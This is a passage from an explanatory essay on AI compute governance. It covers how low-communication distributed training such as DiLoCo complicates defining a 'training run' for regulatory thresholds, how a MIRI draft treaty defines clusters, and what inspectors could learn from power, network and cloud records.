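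Companies still prefer a single campus when they can get enough electricity for it, because long links can fail, each additional site needs its own permits, and a future training method might need more communication between sites. Location is therefore useful for finding the largest training runs, even though it doesn't mark where one run ends and another begins.

### Training with rare exchanges

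Newer methods let sites work alone for long periods. The best known is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", from Google DeepMind. Each site starts a round with the same weights, *θ*, and trains its own copy for a set number of steps. Site *m* finishes with weights *θₘ*. The average change across *M* sites is

Δ = (1/*M*) × Σ(*θ* − *θₘ*)

A second optimizer updates the shared weights using Δ in place of an ordinary gradient, and every site starts the next round from those updated weights. If a round lasts 500 steps, the sites exchange data once every 500 steps instead of after every step.

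*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) found that eight workers training this way did as well as fully synchronised ones while communicating 500 times less. In later research cited by Epoch AI, however, going from one site to eight hurt the model as much as cutting its training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 sites would need about six times the compute to match a single site. This extrapolates far beyond any experiment, but it suggests a real penalty for spreading training across so many sites.

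Developers can also shrink each exchange by rounding the numbers and sending only the largest changes. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) compressed their exchanges more than 146-fold this way in *Covenant-72B*. They trained a 72-billion-weight model over the ordinary internet, with participants who could join and leave freely.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, published by Google researchers in April 2026, describes a training method in which sites do not have to wait for one another. A central program merges updates once a minimum number of sites have sent them, and the other sites catch up later. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year, a single system that could reorganise itself around failures did useful work 40 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for sixteen independent groups. Real training experiments on far fewer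 chips produced models similar in quality to conventionally trained ones. A company might therefore split its training into loosely linked groups for reliability alone, even on one campus.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a test of this method across four US regions, and *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) gives the maximum number of participants in the 72-billion-weight run. The table lists these alongside Nvidia's test and INTELLECT-1, an earlier model trained over the internet.

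| Training run | Weights | Where the chips were | Communication between sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 14 groups on the internet | One exchange after every 38 minutes of training |
| Decoupled DiLoCo test | 12 billion | Four US regions | Links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Up to 20 groups on the internet | One exchange every 30 steps |
| Nvidia test | 340 billion | Two data centres 1,000 km apart | Gradients shared between the sites |

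Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, counting six operations per weight per token. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scored 67.1 percent, against 65.6 percent for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 80.6 percent, against 84.3 percent for Llama 2 70B. The two models learned from different data, and Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the comparison shows that training over the internet works at this size but not that it can match the best current models.

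At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest conventional ones. The compute used in internet runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for leading models. If both trends held, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that organisers can gather enough chips this decade. It compares these efforts with Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins. At its peak, Folding@home had enough computing power for about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. If volunteers could use that much for training, they would pass the EU's threshold without a large data centre.

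Who coordinates the sites matters more to a regulator than how far apart they are. Kryś and colleagues use "distributed" for training that one organisation runs across several sites, and "decentralised" for training by a community with no central coordinator. When one company runs the training, a regulator can ask it about all of its sites at once. Similarly, the compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that fears for oversight are overstated because only around a dozen companies own the relevant data centres. Community training runs are harder to oversee, but so far they have been much smaller.

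### What a distance limit would count

Suppose a law adopted the treaty's 40 km gap limit for training. If four sites in different regions each contributed 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to one model, the law would count four separate runs, all below California's threshold, although the model's total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would exceed it. Raising the limit to 1,000 km would count training across Nvidia's two sites as one run, but it would also group unrelated data centres across half a continent.

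Even a short distance limit could count separate training runs as one. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could train 23 models on the scale of GPT-4 every month. At about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, they would total 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than four times California's threshold, although each model would use only about a fifth of it. Any distance limit long enough to cover one model trained across four regions would also group these 23 models, which share a building.

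### Definitions based on connection

A rule could instead depend on whether chips are connected or work together. Scher and colleagues take this approach in the draft treaty they wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, to stop the development of superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the text as an example of what governments could agree to.

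The draft regulates any "covered chip cluster" with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Chips belong to a networked cluster if they meet any one of three conditions:

- They are in the same place.
- The total bandwidth between separate machines is above 25 Gbit/s.
- They "are networked to perform workloads together".

The executive order required both proximity and a fast connection, so its definition was much narrower. The table assumes that each data centre is big enough to count as a cluster under both definitions.

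| Case | Executive order | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated customers' chips on one fast network in one data centre | One cluster | One cluster |
| Two distant data centres with a fast link, training one model | Two clusters | One cluster |
| Two distant data centres with a fast link, doing unrelated work | Two clusters | One cluster, read literally |
| Twenty groups of eight chips training one model over slow links | None, too little capacity | One cluster |

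Scher and colleagues chose 25 Gbit/s partly because internet connections outside data centres are slower, so ordinary people would not break the rule by accident. But the four regions in the Decoupled DiLoCo test had links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, so neither a 25 nor a 100 Gbit/s limit would have grouped them together. Connection speed has the same weakness as distance, because training methods that exchange data less often can use slower connections. Only the condition about working together still covers such a run.

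The draft requires all covered clusters to be in declared facilities. Before any training above 10²² FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors "physically present at the training facility" must approve it in writing. That wording implies a single facility, but Covenant-72B used far more than 10²² FLOP across up to 20 groups of chips, so inspectors would have had no single place to go. To protect its location rules, the draft also restricts research into distributed methods that would allow dangerous training outside monitored sites. This restriction would come late for DiLoCo, which is already publicly described and which companies have ordinary engineering reasons to use.

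The draft's limits on training do not depend on its definition of a cluster. It defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" (its weights), and the definition sets no limit on time, distance or bandwidth. The commentary cites the threshold treaty's 150 kt cap as a precedent for a fixed number, but the draft does not copy the treaty's way of defining what to count.

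It is sensible to keep the cluster and run definitions separate because mistakes in them have different consequences. If the cluster definition is too broad, inspectors visit a site they could have skipped, whereas too broad a run definition means that several lawful projects are counted as one violation.

The definition of a run still leaves some cases open. It includes large searches where a developer trains many trial models to compare settings, so dozens of models could count as one run. It also does not specify whether successive rounds of later training share the draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP. Inspectors could refuse to approve a second round, but rounds of less than 10²² FLOP need no approval, so the definition would have to settle how those are counted.

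### A shared cloud data centre

Suppose a cloud company rents out 20,000 H100s in one building to 200 customers, who each use 100 chips to train a small model. At the useful speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, the building performs 10²⁴ FLOP in about 35 hours. If location defined a run, the customers together would then reach the MIRI draft's limit for new training, even though each had used only 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, half the level at which the draft requires approval.

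A connection rule fails in the same way if it depends on the capacity of the cables. Cloud companies put their machines on a shared network to be able to assign chips to any customer. As a result, machines used by unrelated customers are connected at high speed. A rule based on joint work correctly separates the 200 customers, because their chips do not contribute to one another's models, but to apply it the regulator needs evidence of what the chips are doing.

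Many chips may also cooperate to answer users' questions with one large model, which isn't training. Reinforcement learning makes it even harder to separate training from other joint work. For INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-weight model, Epoch AI reports that the machines producing the model's attempts at tasks used four times as much compute as the machines updating its weights. A rule that counted only the latter would miss four-fifths of the total.

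The opposite problem arises when one customer rents chips from several cloud companies to train one model, because each company sees only its own share of the run. Kryś and colleagues think regulators might recognise such a run from the volume and destinations of network traffic, but that this would be difficult unless the cloud companies share information.

### What an inspector could observe

An inspector first has to find the chips. Scher and colleagues judge that a data centre with more than 100,000 H100s is hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find one with about 10,000. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect that one with fewer than 100 would be difficult to find. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using satellite images, suppliers' documents and checks of building plans for hidden rooms, but warns that these could miss a well-hidden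 site.

At a declared site, inspectors can track the chips with cameras and guarded gates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of the gates as highly feasible within two years, with the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty as a precedent.

In conventional training, a data centre's chips compute together and then exchange data about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that reads the whole building's supply at least twice a second. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their method detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

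That result partly fills a gap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* pointed out in April 2026 that nobody had published false-alarm rates for this kind of monitoring. But the evidence comes from simulated power data, not a real data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm could set off the alarm. A detected rhythm also does not identify the model.

For that, the inspector needs the operator's records. Under the MIRI draft, operators would declare their workloads and inspectors could have some of them rerun. If the operator supplies a checkpoint, the training data and the code, the inspector can repeat part of the training and compare the results.

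| Evidence | What an inspector can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts, cameras and guarded gates | The most computing the site can do | What the chips are doing |
| Power draw | Whether training is probably under way | Which model, and how many |
| Network traffic | Which machines and sites exchange data, and how much | What an encrypted message contains |
| Cloud companies' records | Which chips a customer used, and for how long | Whether two customers are working together |
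| Declared workloads, partly rerun | Which weights a stage started from, and the compute it used | Any work that the operator did not declare |

### Whether a window could match those limits

The nuclear treaties grouped explosions that a distant seismometer could not separate. A building's power meter likewise cannot separate the computing jobs inside. A regulator could therefore presume that all training at a large site is one run unless the operator's records show otherwise. For the 200 cloud customers, rental records and job logs would show that the total came from 200 small runs. Much of this evidence already exists. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cloud companies collect data on chip-hours, chip types and network layouts for commercial reasons.

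This presumption does not help when one model's training spans several sites. A meter in Ohio and another in Texas could each detect training, but neither would reveal that the two sites were sharing updates.

The test-ban negotiators could safely use a distance limit to treat two explosions as separate, because distant explosions do not add up to a test of a larger weapon. Distant data centres, however, can together produce one larger model. To count that model's compute, the regulator would need to know which weights each site started from and where it sent its updates, which cannot be determined from the distance between the sites or the speed of the cable connecting them.
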